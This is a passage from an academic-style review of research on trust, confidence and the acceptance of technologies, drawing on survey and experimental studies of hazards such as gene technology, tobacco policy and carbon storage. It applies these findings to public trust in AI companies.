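This is still not a direct test of forgiveness, because readers learned directly from the messages whether the manufacturer was competent and had no ambiguous failure to interpret. A better test would tell half the participants that the company shares their values, then describe the same accident to everyone. Hurst and Sintov also varied honesty and concern for the public rather than agreement about aims, so their results concern integrity more than value similarity.

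Values might also affect whether people see skill as a reason for trust. People wouldn't normally trust a burglar more because he is good with locks. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *When does competence matter*, examined whether a person's character affects how much competence contributes to trust. They suggest that assurance from the situation can substitute for good character when people decide whether someone's competence is useful to them. For instance, people might welcome the skill of a company they think unscrupulous if an inspector supervises it.

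### When there is no record

Confidence depends on a record that people can see. A customer who has paid by card a thousand times has good evidence about whether card payments work. But for rare disasters, even a perfect record is weak evidence. If one company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 5% chance, their chances of getting through ten years without one are about 90% (0.99¹⁰) and 60% (0.95¹⁰). Someone who sees ten years without a catastrophe has learned very little about which company she is dealing with, although one is five times as dangerous as the other.

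An AI company also has more difficulty earning confidence through its record, because part of that record comes from earlier models, which could do less damage than the one it is about to release. And customers mostly see how well its products do ordinary tasks. A thousand helpful answers from a chatbot give a user good reason to expect another, but little reason to think the company could contain a system that tried to escape.

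The relevant evidence of an AI developer's performance, such as the results of internal tests, often comes from the company itself. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of keeping most of its containment failures from the public. If a company can leave out failures, people have to trust its honesty before its published record can give them confidence. The performance route then depends on a judgement of integrity, which the model places in the shared-values route.

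People may fall back on broader attitudes when they know nothing about the manager. Siegrist, Gutscher and Earle (2005), in *Perception of risk*, found that people with high general trust and general confidence saw smaller risks than people with low levels, and concluded that both attitudes affect how people perceive new technologies. Someone who generally expects things to turn out well may expect the same of AI without knowing anything about the companies that build it.

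Rules can also substitute for a record of performance. Cvetkovich and Winter describe past performance as one of several "relational assurances", along with enforced laws, fair procedures, accountability and a chance to be heard. Their example is the auction site eBay, where strangers had to send each other money. The site published buyers' ratings of each seller, which gave sellers a record. It also excluded traders it caught cheating and let buyers use accounts that released the money only once the buyer was satisfied. These last two measures protected buyers even when a seller had no ratings.

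*Trust in Risk Management* (Earle, 2010), a review of the research, likewise bases confidence on past behaviour, constraints on future behaviour, or both. People can therefore have confidence in a new technology with no record if they believe the constraints work. But a new safety law has no record either, so its supporters may have to ask people to trust whoever enforces it.

Without assurances, people seem to judge character instead. Cvetkovich and Winter point out that most air passengers rely on safety rules and crew training and pay little attention to the people around them. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many passengers began to scrutinise one another, and those on one flight refused to let the plane leave until a man they distrusted got off. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates why values might matter more for AI than for a technology with decades of safe operation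 behind it. Such judgements can also be unreliable, since passengers can tell very little about a stranger's intentions by looking at him.

In the *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* (2008), Earle and Siegrist conclude that how strongly trust affects perceived risk depends mainly on how morally important a person finds the issue and how familiar she is with it. On this view, two people who trust an AI company equally may differ in how much that trust affects their sense of danger, for example if one works with AI every day and the other has only read about it.

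### Can researchers tell trust from confidence?

The model is useful only if trust and confidence are distinct, and Earle argued in his review that they are. The consensus in other fields separates relational trust, which is based on the relationship between two parties, from calculative trust, which Earle calls "confidence". He found that most studies of trust in risk management were at least partly consistent with that consensus. A year earlier, in *Trust, Confidence, and the 2008 Global Financial Crisis*, he noted that most discussions of the crisis used the two words interchangeably.

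His co-author Siegrist was more doubtful about the research, and in *Trust and Confidence* (2010) drew attention to the difficulty of distinguishing the two concepts in practice. The disagreement matters because a questionnaire can fail to separate two ideas that are distinct in theory.

Hurst and Sintov's survey questions show how this can happen. They measured competence by asking whether people would trust a manufacturer "to do its job well", and integrity by asking whether people would trust it "to do the right thing". For a car maker, both include keeping passengers safe, so a respondent could reasonably give both questions the same answer for the same reason.

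The effects of trust and confidence are hard to separate statistically when the two measures are highly correlated. If they correlate at *r*, the uncertainty about each one's separate effect grows by a factor of 1 / √(1 − *r*²). At a correlation of 0.5 this factor is about 1.15, which hardly matters. At 0.9 it is about 2.3, so a survey would need more than five times as many respondents to be as precise as one with uncorrelated measures. With highly correlated measures, one study may find that values matter and competence doesn't, and the next may find the reverse, by chance alone.

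Definitions also vary between studies. *HIV risk perception, trust and PrEP adherence among participants*, a study of a prevention trial in South Africa, uses the model but defines trust as belief in another party's "reliability, honesty and competence", so its definition of trust includes part of the performance route. It describes confidence as belief in one's own abilities or those of one's team or organisation. Results from such a study can't settle whether Earle and Siegrist's two routes exist.

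The same difficulty has arisen with Mayer and colleagues' three qualities of ability, benevolence and integrity. *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?* reports that researchers still dispute whether people's answers separate into those three factors. Some prefer to divide trust into one kind based on thinking and another based on feeling. Twyman and colleagues warn against assuming that this division matches the one between competence and motives.

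Experiments can do more than surveys to settle this dispute, but the experiment with the two advisers does not settle it. It showed that values and accuracy each influence how much people rely on an adviser. We would expect that result if values produce trust and accuracy produces confidence, but also if people form a single overall opinion of each adviser and both kinds of information make it more favorable.

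A sharper test would change only one kind of information, then measure trust and confidence separately. If people have a single overall opinion of a company, a better safety record should raise their ratings of its values as well as their confidence in it. In the model, information about performance affects confidence, so a better record alone should leave trust in the company's motives roughly unchanged. Changing only the information about a company's values would be less informative. The model already allows trust to affect confidence, so either account could explain a rise in both ratings.

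Research on AI has the same problem. Song and Hu (2026), in *The dynamics of human trust in AI*, separate instrumental trust, which concerns what an AI system can do, from value trust, which concerns its moral conduct. One of their sample questions for value trust is whether AI can effectively avoid biased and discriminatory output. Avoiding such output requires both good intentions and considerable technical skill from the developer, so a low score could reflect doubts about either.

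## Which of the two predicts trust better in studies of other hazards

In several surveys, the same people rated a hazard manager on whether it shares their values and whether it is competent. Shared values usually predicted trust better. But competence also mattered in nearly all of these surveys, and people who rated a manager highly on one tended to rate it highly on the other, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the difference.

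### Gene technology, dioxin and tobacco

Allum (2007), in *An empirical test of competing theories of hazard-related trust*, studied what people thought of the scientists who develop genetically modified food. Allum used structural equation modelling, which combines each person's answers to several questions into an estimate of an underlying judgement. It then estimates how well each judgement predicts an outcome when the others stay the same. People's belief that the scientists shared their values was the most important predictor of how risky they considered the food, and their belief in the scientists' technical competence was also important.

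This result concerns perceived risk, so it is only indirect evidence about what makes people trust the scientists. For example, a gardener might admire plant geneticists' skill but think they care more about yields than about wild flowers, and so conclude that modified crops are dangerous. She might still trust them to tell her whether a modified tomato is safe to eat.

In *Trust and attitude in consumer food choices under risk*, Graffeo, Savadori and colleagues (2004) measured trust separately. They gave 104 Italian consumers an alarming text about dioxin, a toxic chemical that builds up in animal fat. The text described a 1999 scandal over contaminated Belgian chicken and mentioned recent cases in the participants' region. The participants then said whether they would buy salmon or chicken for a family dinner. They also rated breeders, sellers and food safety authorities from 1 to 5 on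 trust, competence, concern for consumers' health, shared values and truthfulness.

People trusted these three groups more if they thought the groups were competent and truthful and had values similar to their own. Perceived concern for consumers' health affected trust only indirectly, because people who saw such concern were more willing to believe the information they received.

Shared values were also the best predictor of whether people would buy the food, with standardised weights of 0.37 for salmon and 0.45 for chicken. Trust did not predict buying after controlling for shared values and people's attitudes to eating the food. This does not fit well with the theory that shared values work by producing trust. Graffeo and colleagues suggest that people answer a general question about trust with a summary judgement, which includes considerations unrelated to eating the food. The study was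 also small, and the standard errors of its weights were roughly 0.1, so it could not reliably distinguish a weight of 0.2 from one of 0.3.

Nakayachi and Cvetkovich (2010) conducted a much larger survey for *Public Trust in Government Concerning Tobacco Control in Japan*. They selected 2,600 adults at random from across the country, and 1,394 agreed to take part. Respondents rated how much they trusted the government's tobacco policy, how fair and competent the government was, and how similar its values were to their own. Value similarity was the strongest predictor of trust. Of the three studies, this is the clearest evidence for Earle and Cvetkovich's theory, because its outcome is trust and its sample resembles the general public.

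### General trust and critical trust

All these comparisons assume that people hold separate opinions about a manager's values and its competence. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, give reason to doubt this. They asked people in Britain about the government's regulation of five risks, including genetically modified food and radioactive waste. They then used principal-component analysis to look for a small number of dimensions that could account for most of the differences in people's answers.

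"Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation" identified two dimensions of trust in government. The first, general trust, covered competence, care, fairness and openness. The second was scepticism about how the government makes and carries out its policies. Respondents who thought the government competent mostly thought it caring as well, although the dispute about values and competence treats skill and good intentions as rival explanations of trust.

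People's views of the government were surprisingly similar for all five risks. Many respondents may have applied their general opinion of the government to both radioactive waste and genetically modified food. If so, we can learn little from their answers about how they would judge an organisation with a single task.

Since the two dimensions are separate, a person can score high on both. This combination, called critical trust, means relying on an institution while staying sceptical of it. For example, a commuter may think the rail safety regulator is underfunded and acts only after a crash, but still take the train every morning because she believes its inspectors are competent and well-meaning. Poortinga and Pidgeon argued that a society may often be better off with critical but involved citizens than with fully trusting ones. They developed the idea further with Walls in *Scepticism,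 reliance and risk managing institutions* (2007).

A survey with only one question about trust cannot identify such people. On a scale from 1 to 7, the commuter might choose 4 because her doubts offset her reliance, while her neighbour might choose it because he has never thought about rail safety. A researcher who compared the effects of values and competence on this score would treat both as equally trusting.

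However, critical trust may be partly a product of the questionnaire. Two dimensions can emerge simply because some statements praise an institution and others criticise it. A respondent who tends to agree with whatever she reads will endorse both kinds and look like a critical truster, even if she has no considered view.

In 2006 the same researchers tried to combine the rival accounts in one model and tested it on three datasets. The model included value similarity, people's prior attitudes to the technology and the dimensions of trust, so both values and competence could matter. Prior attitudes belong in such a model because liking a technology may lead people to trust its regulator, as the researchers had argued in 2005.

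### Why the weights can mislead

Hamm, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) show in *On the influence of trust in predicting rural land owner cooperation* that people's judgements of an institution can be closely correlated. They surveyed 645 rural landowners in Nebraska about the state's Game and Parks Commission, which needs voluntary help because more than 95% of the state's land is private. The landowners rated the Commission's care for the public, its competence, the fairness of its procedures and the similarity of its values to their own, as well as their confidence that it would do its job well. The questions came from an earlier project that had tested more than 100 to find those that distinguished between these concepts.

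These five judgements were nevertheless strongly correlated. After correction for measurement error, the weakest correlation was 0.87, between competence and value similarity. Care and confidence correlated at 0.98.

The landowners distinguished somewhat between the five judgements, since a model that kept them separate fitted their answers better than a model with only one. But the judgements overlapped too much for Hamm and colleagues to test each one's separate effect on cooperation, so they combined the five into one overall evaluation. This evaluation predicted how willing landowners were to let the Commission do conservation work on their land or open it to visitors, with weights of 0.21 to 0.24.

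The landowners may have had little reason to separate skill from motives, because 44% had never had contact with the Commission's staff. Someone who has seen a well-meaning warden mishandle a controlled burn can more easily tell the two apart.

A formula shows how sensitive regression weights become when two judgements overlap this much. Suppose that values correlate with trust at *a*, competence correlates with trust at *b*, and the two judgements correlate with each other at *r*. The weight for values, with competence held constant, is

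(*a* − *r* × *b*) / (1 − *r*²)

and the weight for competence is the same with *a* and *b* exchanged. The table applies this to two invented surveys in which *r* is 0.87, as it was in Nebraska.

| Survey | Values and trust (*a*) | Competence and trust (*b*) | Weight for values | Weight for competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

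Researchers would report that values matter more than twice as much as competence in the first survey and less than half as much in the second. With 100 respondents in each, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.04 between the two correlations. If values and competence correlated with each other at only 0.3, the first survey would give weights of 0.55 and 0.49, and researchers would not treat the difference as important.

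Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove a halo effect, in which a general liking for an organisation raises people's ratings of everything about it. Suppose nobody in a survey has a real opinion of a company's values or competence, and everyone answers the questions about values, competence and trust according to how much they like the company, with some random variation. If liking correlates with each answer at 0.8, any two answers correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A regression would then give values and competence a weight of 0.39 each, and together they would appear to explain half of the variation in trust, although neither influences it.

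A halo can also make one predictor look stronger than the other when it isn't. Suppose the survey measures value similarity with six questions and competence with one. The average of six answers reflects people's liking more accurately than a single answer, so liking might correlate at 0.9 with the values score and at only 0.7 with the competence score. If liking still correlates at 0.8 with trust, the weight for values rises to 0.61 and the weight for competence falls to 0.18. Values then seem more than three times as important as competence only because the researchers measured them better.

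Even without a halo effect, standardised weights depend on how much people disagree in their ratings of competence and values. Suppose a water regulator gains half a point of trust for each extra point in perceived competence, and the same for each extra point in value similarity. Nearly everyone thinks it competent, but people disagree about its values, so the standard deviation is only 0.5 for competence ratings and 1.5 for value similarity ratings. If the standard deviation of trust is 1.25, the standardised weights are 0.5 × 1.5 / 1.25 = 0.6 for values and 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.2 for competence.

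If a scandal lowered everyone's view of this regulator's competence by two points, trust in it would fall by a full point, exactly as much as after a two-point fall in perceived value similarity. A manager of the regulator who read the survey might still decide that competence hardly matters, because the weights reflect what distinguishes people who trust the regulator from people who don't. That may differ from what the regulator needs to keep their trust.

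### What the reviews found, and why workplaces look different

*Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation* (Weber, Lee and Kosson, 2026) reviews 69 studies of trust in risk and science communication and concludes that transparency, empathy and perceived value similarity strengthen trust more than claims of expertise alone. This seems to favour values, though claiming expertise is different from having other people recognise it. A company might persuade far more people by going ten years without an accident than by calling its engineers world-leading.

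Weber and colleagues' selection of studies may also have favoured values. They left out research on consumers and on technologies such as cloud computing if it treated trust as a matter of system reliability or assured performance. This was reasonable for a review about communication, but it removed some of the studies in which we would most expect competence to be the better predictor of trust.

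Of the 43 quantitative studies in the review, 33 were one-time surveys. Only five were experiments, and only one followed the same people over time. Most of the evidence is therefore open to the halo effect, and combining studies that share this weakness does not remove it.

Earle's 2010 review doesn't settle the question either. It supports a distinction between relational trust and confidence, but that is little evidence about which of them is stronger.

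Values have less of an advantage in research on workplaces. A 2007 meta-analysis by Jason Colquitt and colleagues pooled the results of many studies of the three qualities in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's framework. Ability, benevolence and integrity all correlated with trust at between 0.6 and 0.7. Benevolence and integrity had no clear lead over ability, though we might expect one if values mattered more than skill.

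Some of the contrast is statistical, because Colquitt and colleagues report simple correlations, whereas studies of hazards often report weights that hold other judgements constant. In the invented surveys, correlations of 0.70 and 0.66 became weights of 0.52 and 0.21. The meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues also differs in covering benevolence and integrity rather than agreement about aims.

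The two settings might also really differ. Colleagues see each other's work every day, so an accountant soon learns whether the person at the next desk makes mistakes. Residents near a chemical plant rarely see how well its staff do their jobs. Colleagues also tend to agree on what their employer is trying to achieve, while the public may disagree about whether the plant should exist. When people's aims differ little, value similarity can't explain much of the difference in whom they trust.

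*How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 338 studies of trust between individuals. In the experiments, the best predictors of whether someone seemed trustworthy were the person's reputation and how close the two people were. Reputation resembles a record of past performance, and closeness is somewhat like similarity, so competence and shared values both appear to have counterparts in personal relationships. But people can have a reputation for honesty as well as for skill. Only 60 of the 2,185 effect sizes came from experiments, and the meta-analysis left out trust in organisations.

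### When each judgement might matter more

Siegrist concluded in his 2021 review that the importance of trust varies by hazard and group of people. The relative importance of shared values and competence may vary too. The table lists conditions that could affect it and the state of the evidence for each.

| Condition | Judgement that should matter more | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about the goals | Values | Partial test with two tobacco policies |
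| People find the issue morally important | Values | Tests of how trust affects perceived risk, but hardly any of what produces trust |
| People know little about the hazard | Values | Conflicting tests of how trust affects perceived risk |
| The manager has a visible record | Competence | Experimental evidence that a record matters, but none that it makes values matter less |

The best evidence on disagreement about goals comes from the Japanese tobacco survey. Most people supported a ban on smoking by minors, but opinion was divided on a higher tobacco tax. Perceived competence predicted trust better than perceived fairness did for the ban, and the reverse was true for the tax.

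This makes sense if people ask about competence once they agree on the aim. Parents who all want to keep cigarettes away from 15-year-olds may still wonder whether the government can stop shops from selling to them. A government can clearly raise a tax, but a smoker on a low income may ask why he should be the one to pay. However, the two policies differ in more than how controversial they are, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of controversy. Value similarity was also the strongest predictor overall, so the evidence that the issue matters is about the relative importance of competence and fairness, not of competence and values.

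A manager can also have several goals. Johnson and White (2010), in *The Importance of Multiple Performance Criteria for Understanding Trust in Risk Managers*, asked people about the redevelopment of contaminated land and about drinking water standards. They measured perceived performance separately for goals such as public health, environmental protection and cost control. Perceived performance on these goals together explained people's overall trust significantly better than perceived performance on public health alone.

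Some of their results show how hard it is to separate competence from values, because the same trait could raise or lower trust depending on the goal people had in mind. In the study of contaminated land, people who thought developers were willing to act under uncertainty trusted them more when the goal was to control costs and less when it was to protect the environment. Similarly, people who saw this willingness in local councillors trusted them more when the goal was to improve the local economy and less when it was to protect the environment.

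Asking only one question about competence can obscure how much competence matters to trust, in studies of contaminated land as in studies of AI companies. A resident might think a land developer is excellent at finishing on budget but hopeless at removing arsenic from the soil.

Shared values might matter more to trust when an issue is morally important, because people who care about the issue have views of their own to compare with the manager's. In their work on moral importance, Earle and Siegrist studied how strongly trust affects perceived risk, not what produces trust. The nearest thing to a test is another result from Japan, where Nakayachi and Cvetkovich found only a weak link between value similarity and trust among respondents who had little concern about tobacco policy and no clear opinion on it. The theory of salient values predicts this, since these people had no salient values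 on the subject. But people can be very concerned about an issue without seeing it as a moral one, as a smoker may be about the price of cigarettes.

Lack of knowledge is a more doubtful condition, because people who cannot assess a manager's technical decisions could judge it by its qualifications as easily as by its values. Research has mostly examined whether people who know little rely more on trust of any kind when they judge risks. Pauer and colleagues tested this with 1,070 people and 33 hazards. The weight of trust in predicting perceived risk was −0.15 among people who knew less about a hazard and −0.18 among those who knew more. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what Siegrist and Cvetkovich originally found.

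The pattern also reversed when Pauer and colleagues looked at whether people thought the authorities wanted to prevent harm, rather than at confidence in the authorities. Earlier work had suggested that when people lack knowledge, trust in motives matters more than trust in competence. Even there, the difference was marginal because the two kinds of trust correlated so strongly.

The Nebraska survey also suggests that people may rely more on their opinion of an institution when they know more about it. For unpaid public access to their land, landowners' overall evaluation of the Commission had a weight of 0.34 among those who knew where it could make binding rules and 0.16 among those who did not. The weight was 0.41 among landowners with more experience of its staff and 0.15 among those with less. Landowners who have not met the staff may have less basis for an opinion of the Commission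 and so decide on other grounds. But these differences appeared for only one of the four forms of cooperation in the survey. Because Hamm and colleagues had merged the five judgements, they also could not see whether knowledge changed the balance between values and competence.

Competence should count for more in trust when people can see a manager's record, since they can then judge the manager by its results. In the experiment by Twyman and colleagues, students saw both advisers' records and still favoured advisers who shared their values. But because every student saw the records, the experiment could not show whether values would have counted for more without them.

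We also cannot conclude from the experiment which of the two is stronger in general, because the researchers chose how much the advisers differed. The worse adviser's errors were four times as large as the better one's. If they had been forty times as large, accuracy would probably have mattered far more than opinions about money and morals, while shared values might have determined whom people trusted if both advisers had been almost equally accurate. The relative strength of the two also depends on the size of the gap outside the laboratory, where the difference in competence between two hazard managers may be enormous or too small to notice.

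## How trust in an organisation turns into acceptance of its technology

Companies and governments usually want trust because they hope it will bring acceptance. Surveys find that people who trust an organisation tend to accept its technology, but researchers disagree about why. Some think trusting an organisation makes people see its technology as safer and more useful. Others think people like or dislike the technology first, and trust or distrust the organisation accordingly.

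### Two explanations of the same correlation

Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, used a sample of 1,001 Swiss citizens to test the idea that trust comes first. As in the model for the Zürich students, people who trust the institutions that use gene technology see greater benefits and smaller risks in it. Siegrist's model adds that these two perceptions determine whether people accept the technology, and that trust influences acceptance only through them. The model fitted the answers very well. Eiser, Miles and Frewer later called it the causal chain account.

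As a hypothetical example, suppose that one standard deviation more trust raises perceived benefit by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers perceived risk by 0.4. Suppose also that acceptance rises by 0.6 for each standard deviation of benefit and falls by 0.3 for each standard deviation of risk. More trust then raises acceptance by 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 standard deviations, most of it through perceived benefit. *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology* reports a similar pattern in a more recent survey, where trust influenced acceptance only through perceived benefit and risk, and perceived benefit had the greatest effect.

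Perceived benefits and risks depend on more than trust, so people can trust an organisation more and still accept its technology less. Women in Siegrist's survey trusted the institutions more than men did, but they saw smaller benefits in gene technology and were less willing to accept it.

In the associationist account, which Eiser, Miles and Frewer discussed in 2002, a person's general attitude to a technology shapes their judgements of its risks, its benefits and the companies behind it. A man who finds altering genes repulsive may say that modified maize is dangerous, that it does farmers little good and that the companies behind it are dishonest. His answers agree because he bases them all on the same feeling, and his distrust of the companies has no influence of its own.

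The two accounts predict different effects when trust rises. Suppose an AI company lets independent inspectors into its laboratories, and this makes people trust it more. If the causal chain account is right, they should see its models as safer and more useful, and become more willing to have them in schools and hospitals. If the associationist account is right, they will be no more willing than before unless the inspections also change how they feel about AI. A model that helped cure a common cancer might change those feelings. People would then trust the company more too, although they had learned nothing new about its honesty or safety record.

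### Evidence from genetically modified food

*Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) compared the two accounts using three datasets on British public attitudes to genetically modified food. The results favoured the associationist account. Trust in risk regulators seemed to reflect how acceptable people found the food rather than determine it. Affect, or how good or bad people feel about something, accounted for much of the overlap between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptability.

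We would expect this overlap whether feelings come first or trust shaped them long ago. A woman who lost faith in food regulators during a scandal in her twenties may now simply dislike modified food. If researchers control for dislike of modified food, distrust like hers no longer seems to matter, even though it caused the dislike.

In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) came closer to establishing the order of events with an experiment. They first measured attitudes to genetic modification in food production among 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The consumers then read either information about a specific product or balanced, general information. The researchers attributed the material to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. Afterwards the consumers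 evaluated a modified beer or yoghurt and said how much they trusted the source.

The information had little effect on readers' attitudes to modified food, and their opinions of the source contributed very little to the changes that did occur. Those opinions should have mattered more if trust drives attitudes. How much readers trusted the source seemed to depend on what they already thought of modified food, and their attitudes even influenced what they believed about the source's motives. Someone who says that an AI company has bad intentions may therefore mainly be expressing a dislike of AI.

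The experiment is good evidence that attitudes affect trust. It is weaker evidence that trust doesn't affect attitudes, because when a text persuades hardly anyone, trust in its source has little chance to make a difference.

Support for a technology may also increase trust in the scientists behind it. Kelley (2014), in *Beware of feedback effects among trust, risk and public opinion*, analysed five national surveys with 8,730 Australian respondents. In a model that allowed trust to influence support for genetic modification but not the reverse, trust in scientists was about three quarters as important as approval of goals such as cheaper food and prosperous farmers. Kelley warns that such estimates can be badly biased, because supporters of genetic modification may want to believe scientists who call it safe, and a model that ignores this attributes the whole correlation to the effect of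 trust.

Evidence from nuclear power gives some support to the causal chain account, because researchers measured trust before an accident. Pauer and colleagues cite a study by Visschers and Siegrist in which trust five months before the 2011 Fukushima accident predicted the public's response to the risk afterwards. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* adds that trust in that study affected perceived risks and benefits both before and after the accident, and that these perceptions in turn affected acceptance of nuclear power stations. The accident cannot have caused trust reported months earlier. But people may have trusted the operators in 2010 because they already liked nuclear power, which would also have made them calmer after the accident.

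The two accounts may apply at different times. *The role of trust in the affective evaluation of novel risks* (2009) argues that trust can create feelings about a technology, particularly in new situations, and found support for this in attitudes to carbon dioxide storage. Someone who has only just heard of carbon storage has no settled opinion of it, so she may have to rely on what she thinks of the companies involved. By contrast, many shoppers in the experiment by Frewer and colleagues probably had settled opinions about modified food. If this is right, AI companies have more to gain from trust among people who have not yet made up their minds about AI. Tang and colleagues still list the order of trust, perceived risk and acceptance as unresolved in 2026.

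### How much does trust explain?

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, doubted that trust mattered much. In *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (2001), he put the typical correlation between trust and perceived risk at about 0.3, which means that trust accounts for only about 9% of the differences in how risky people think something is.

Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, discusses one exception, a 1999 study in which Siegrist found a strong link between trust and perceived risk. Siegrist measured both with similar attitude statements, while most researchers used separate ratings. Sjöberg attributes the strong link to this shared format. For example, people who choose extreme answers to one set of statements may also do so for the other, whatever they think of the technology.

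Sjöberg's own explanation is that people worry because they believe science has limits. Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg interviewed residents of two small Swedish communities that had voted against further studies for a nuclear waste repository. Some did not really distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities, but still did not want the waste. Sjöberg found that the belief that a technology has many unknown effects predicted perceived risk better than trust did, among both politicians and the public. Nuclear waste experts, by contrast, seemed to think that little in their field was unknown.

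People can trust an AI company and still fear its technology, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute about values and competence. Someone might consider the company's staff honest, well-meaning and as skilled as anyone, but think nobody understands such systems well enough. The company could not reassure this person by showing that it shares their values or by hiring better engineers.

One reply is that an average correlation hides large differences between hazards. If people rely on trust mainly for hazards they know little about, as Siegrist and Cvetkovich found, trust could matter a great deal for a new technology even if it matters little on average. But Pauer and colleagues could not replicate that pattern. They found that the correlations varied considerably between hazards but averaged only −0.16 between trust and perceived risk and 0.16 between trust and perceived benefit,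 which is closer to Sjöberg's view.

Another possible reply is that trust affects how people interpret the unknown. According to Tang and colleagues, trust can make uncertainty seem manageable, while distrust can make it look like evidence of concealment or incompetence. If an AI company admits that it can't fully explain how its models work, someone who trusts it may take this as ordinary scientific caution, while someone who distrusts it may wonder what else it hasn't mentioned. If so, an analysis that treats trust and belief in unknown effects as competing predictors would underestimate the influence of trust, because part of that influence comes from how trust affects the belief.

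Even a correlation of 0.3 could matter politically if trust is the cause. Suppose half of the population thinks a technology is too dangerous to allow, and perceived risk follows a bell curve. If everyone's trust rose by one standard deviation and perceived risk fell by 0.3 standard deviations, the share of opponents would drop from 50% to about 38%, enough to change the result of most referendums. However, one standard deviation is a large rise in trust for a whole population.

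Sjöberg also reports a finding by Mattias Viklund that neither account easily explains. In four Western European countries, perceived risk was more closely related to trust in people generally than to trust in those who manage the particular hazard. We would expect the opposite from the causal chain account, because the managers are the ones who can make the hazard safer. The associationist account has difficulty too, because someone who dislikes nuclear power has a reason to think badly of its operators but not of people in general.

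Trust can also be a weak predictor of acceptance. Mallinson (2018), in *Why Rational Argument Fails*, found in a large, nationally representative British sample that trust in institutions only slightly influenced whether people accepted genetically modified food. Emotional dislike of genetically modified food and beliefs about the sanctity of food mattered much more.

### Two experiments on carbon storage

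In 2021, Siegrist called for more experiments on whether trust influences people's attitudes to a technology or results from them. *Competence‐Based and Integrity‐Based Trust as Predictors of Acceptance* (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2009) had reported two such experiments on carbon capture and storage, which captures carbon dioxide and keeps it in underground sites such as empty gas fields. One experiment varied an organisation's competence and the other its integrity. Terwel's doctoral thesis, *Origins and consequences of public trust* (2009), gives the full details.

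In the competence experiment, 73 students at Leiden University read about "Organization A", which had a say in decisions about carbon storage. Half read that it had "quite a lot of knowledge about and experience with" carbon dioxide issues and that its information was often accurate. The other half read that its knowledge and experience were limited and its information was not always accurate. Within each half, some students learned that the organisation favoured carbon storage and others that it opposed it.

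Everyone then read about the same two benefits and two risks, all attributed to the organisation. One benefit was that storage would help to limit climate change, and one risk was that it would come at the expense of more sustainable solutions. The students rated these benefits and risks and answered questions about acceptance, such as whether they would support carbon storage or pay more for products made with it.

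The integrity experiment followed the same procedure with 75 other students. One text described the organisation as rather honest, open to critical questions and objective regardless of its own interests, and added that a journalism board had recently named it one of the most reliable organisations. The other text described it as rather dishonest, seldom open and often misleading, and said the board had named it one of the least reliable.

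The table shows the students' average acceptance of carbon storage on a seven-point scale.

| Description of the organisation | In favour of storage | Against storage |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 4.71 | 3.28 |
| Not competent | 4.25 | 4.60 |
| Honest | 4.78 | 4.11 |
| Dishonest | 3.59 | 4.72 |

Students who read about a competent organisation tended to adopt its position, but an incompetent organisation's position had no reliable effect. Students who read about a dishonest organisation accepted carbon storage more if the organisation opposed it. An honest organisation's position had no reliable effect, although students accepted storage 0.67 points more when the organisation favoured it. With fewer than 20 students in a typical group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

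Terwel and colleagues had predicted this pattern from research on how people form impressions of each other. When people judge someone's ability, they give more weight to good news than to bad, but when they judge integrity, they give more weight to bad news. One brilliant game shows that a chess player is skilled, and a poor game may only mean that she was tired. But one forged invoice is stronger evidence about an accountant's honesty than many correct ones.

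Perceived benefits explained the results of the competence experiment, as the causal chain account predicts. Students rated the benefits of storage at 5.56 when a competent organisation favoured it and at 4.15 when a competent organisation opposed it. Once the analysis controlled for these ratings, the combined effect of competence and position on acceptance was no longer significant. Students also saw smaller risks when a competent organisation favoured storage, but their risk ratings did not predict whether they accepted it.

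In the integrity experiment, perceived benefits did not reliably explain the effect. Terwel suggests that students reacted emotionally to a dishonest organisation, rejected what it wanted, and then played down the benefits to justify the rejection. The data fitted better with acceptance as the cause and perceived benefits as the result. Terwel proposes that the causal chain account may be right for trust based on competence, and something like the associationist account for trust based on integrity.

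The evidence for this explanation is thin, although it would settle the debate neatly. Terwel came up with it after seeing the results and had not measured the students' emotions. The students also rated benefits and acceptance in the same questionnaire, so the only evidence for which came first is statistical.

The results also contradict part of the associationist account. The students' trust in the organisation depended mainly on which text the researchers had given them, so it could not simply have reflected how they already felt about carbon storage. Yet the text also affected whether they accepted carbon storage. At least when the technology is unfamiliar and the organisation is anonymous, information about whether to trust the organisation can change whether people accept its technology.

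### What distrust costs an organisation that promotes its own technology

An AI company nearly always favours its own technology, so it most resembles the organisation in favour of carbon storage. For that organisation, a reputation for low rather than high competence reduced acceptance by 0.46 points (from 4.71 to 4.25), while a reputation for dishonesty rather than honesty reduced it by 1.19 points (from 4.78 to 3.59).

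Part of the difference arises because the texts about honesty changed trust more than those about competence. Average trust was 5.24 for the competent organisation and 3.52 for the incompetent one, a gap of 1.72 points. It was 5.11 for the honest organisation and 3.05 for the dishonest one, a gap of 2.06.

| Reason for distrust | Loss of acceptance | Loss of trust | Acceptance lost per point of trust |
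|---|---|---|---|
| Low competence | 0.46 | 1.72 | 0.27 |
| Low integrity | 1.19 | 2.06 | 0.58 |

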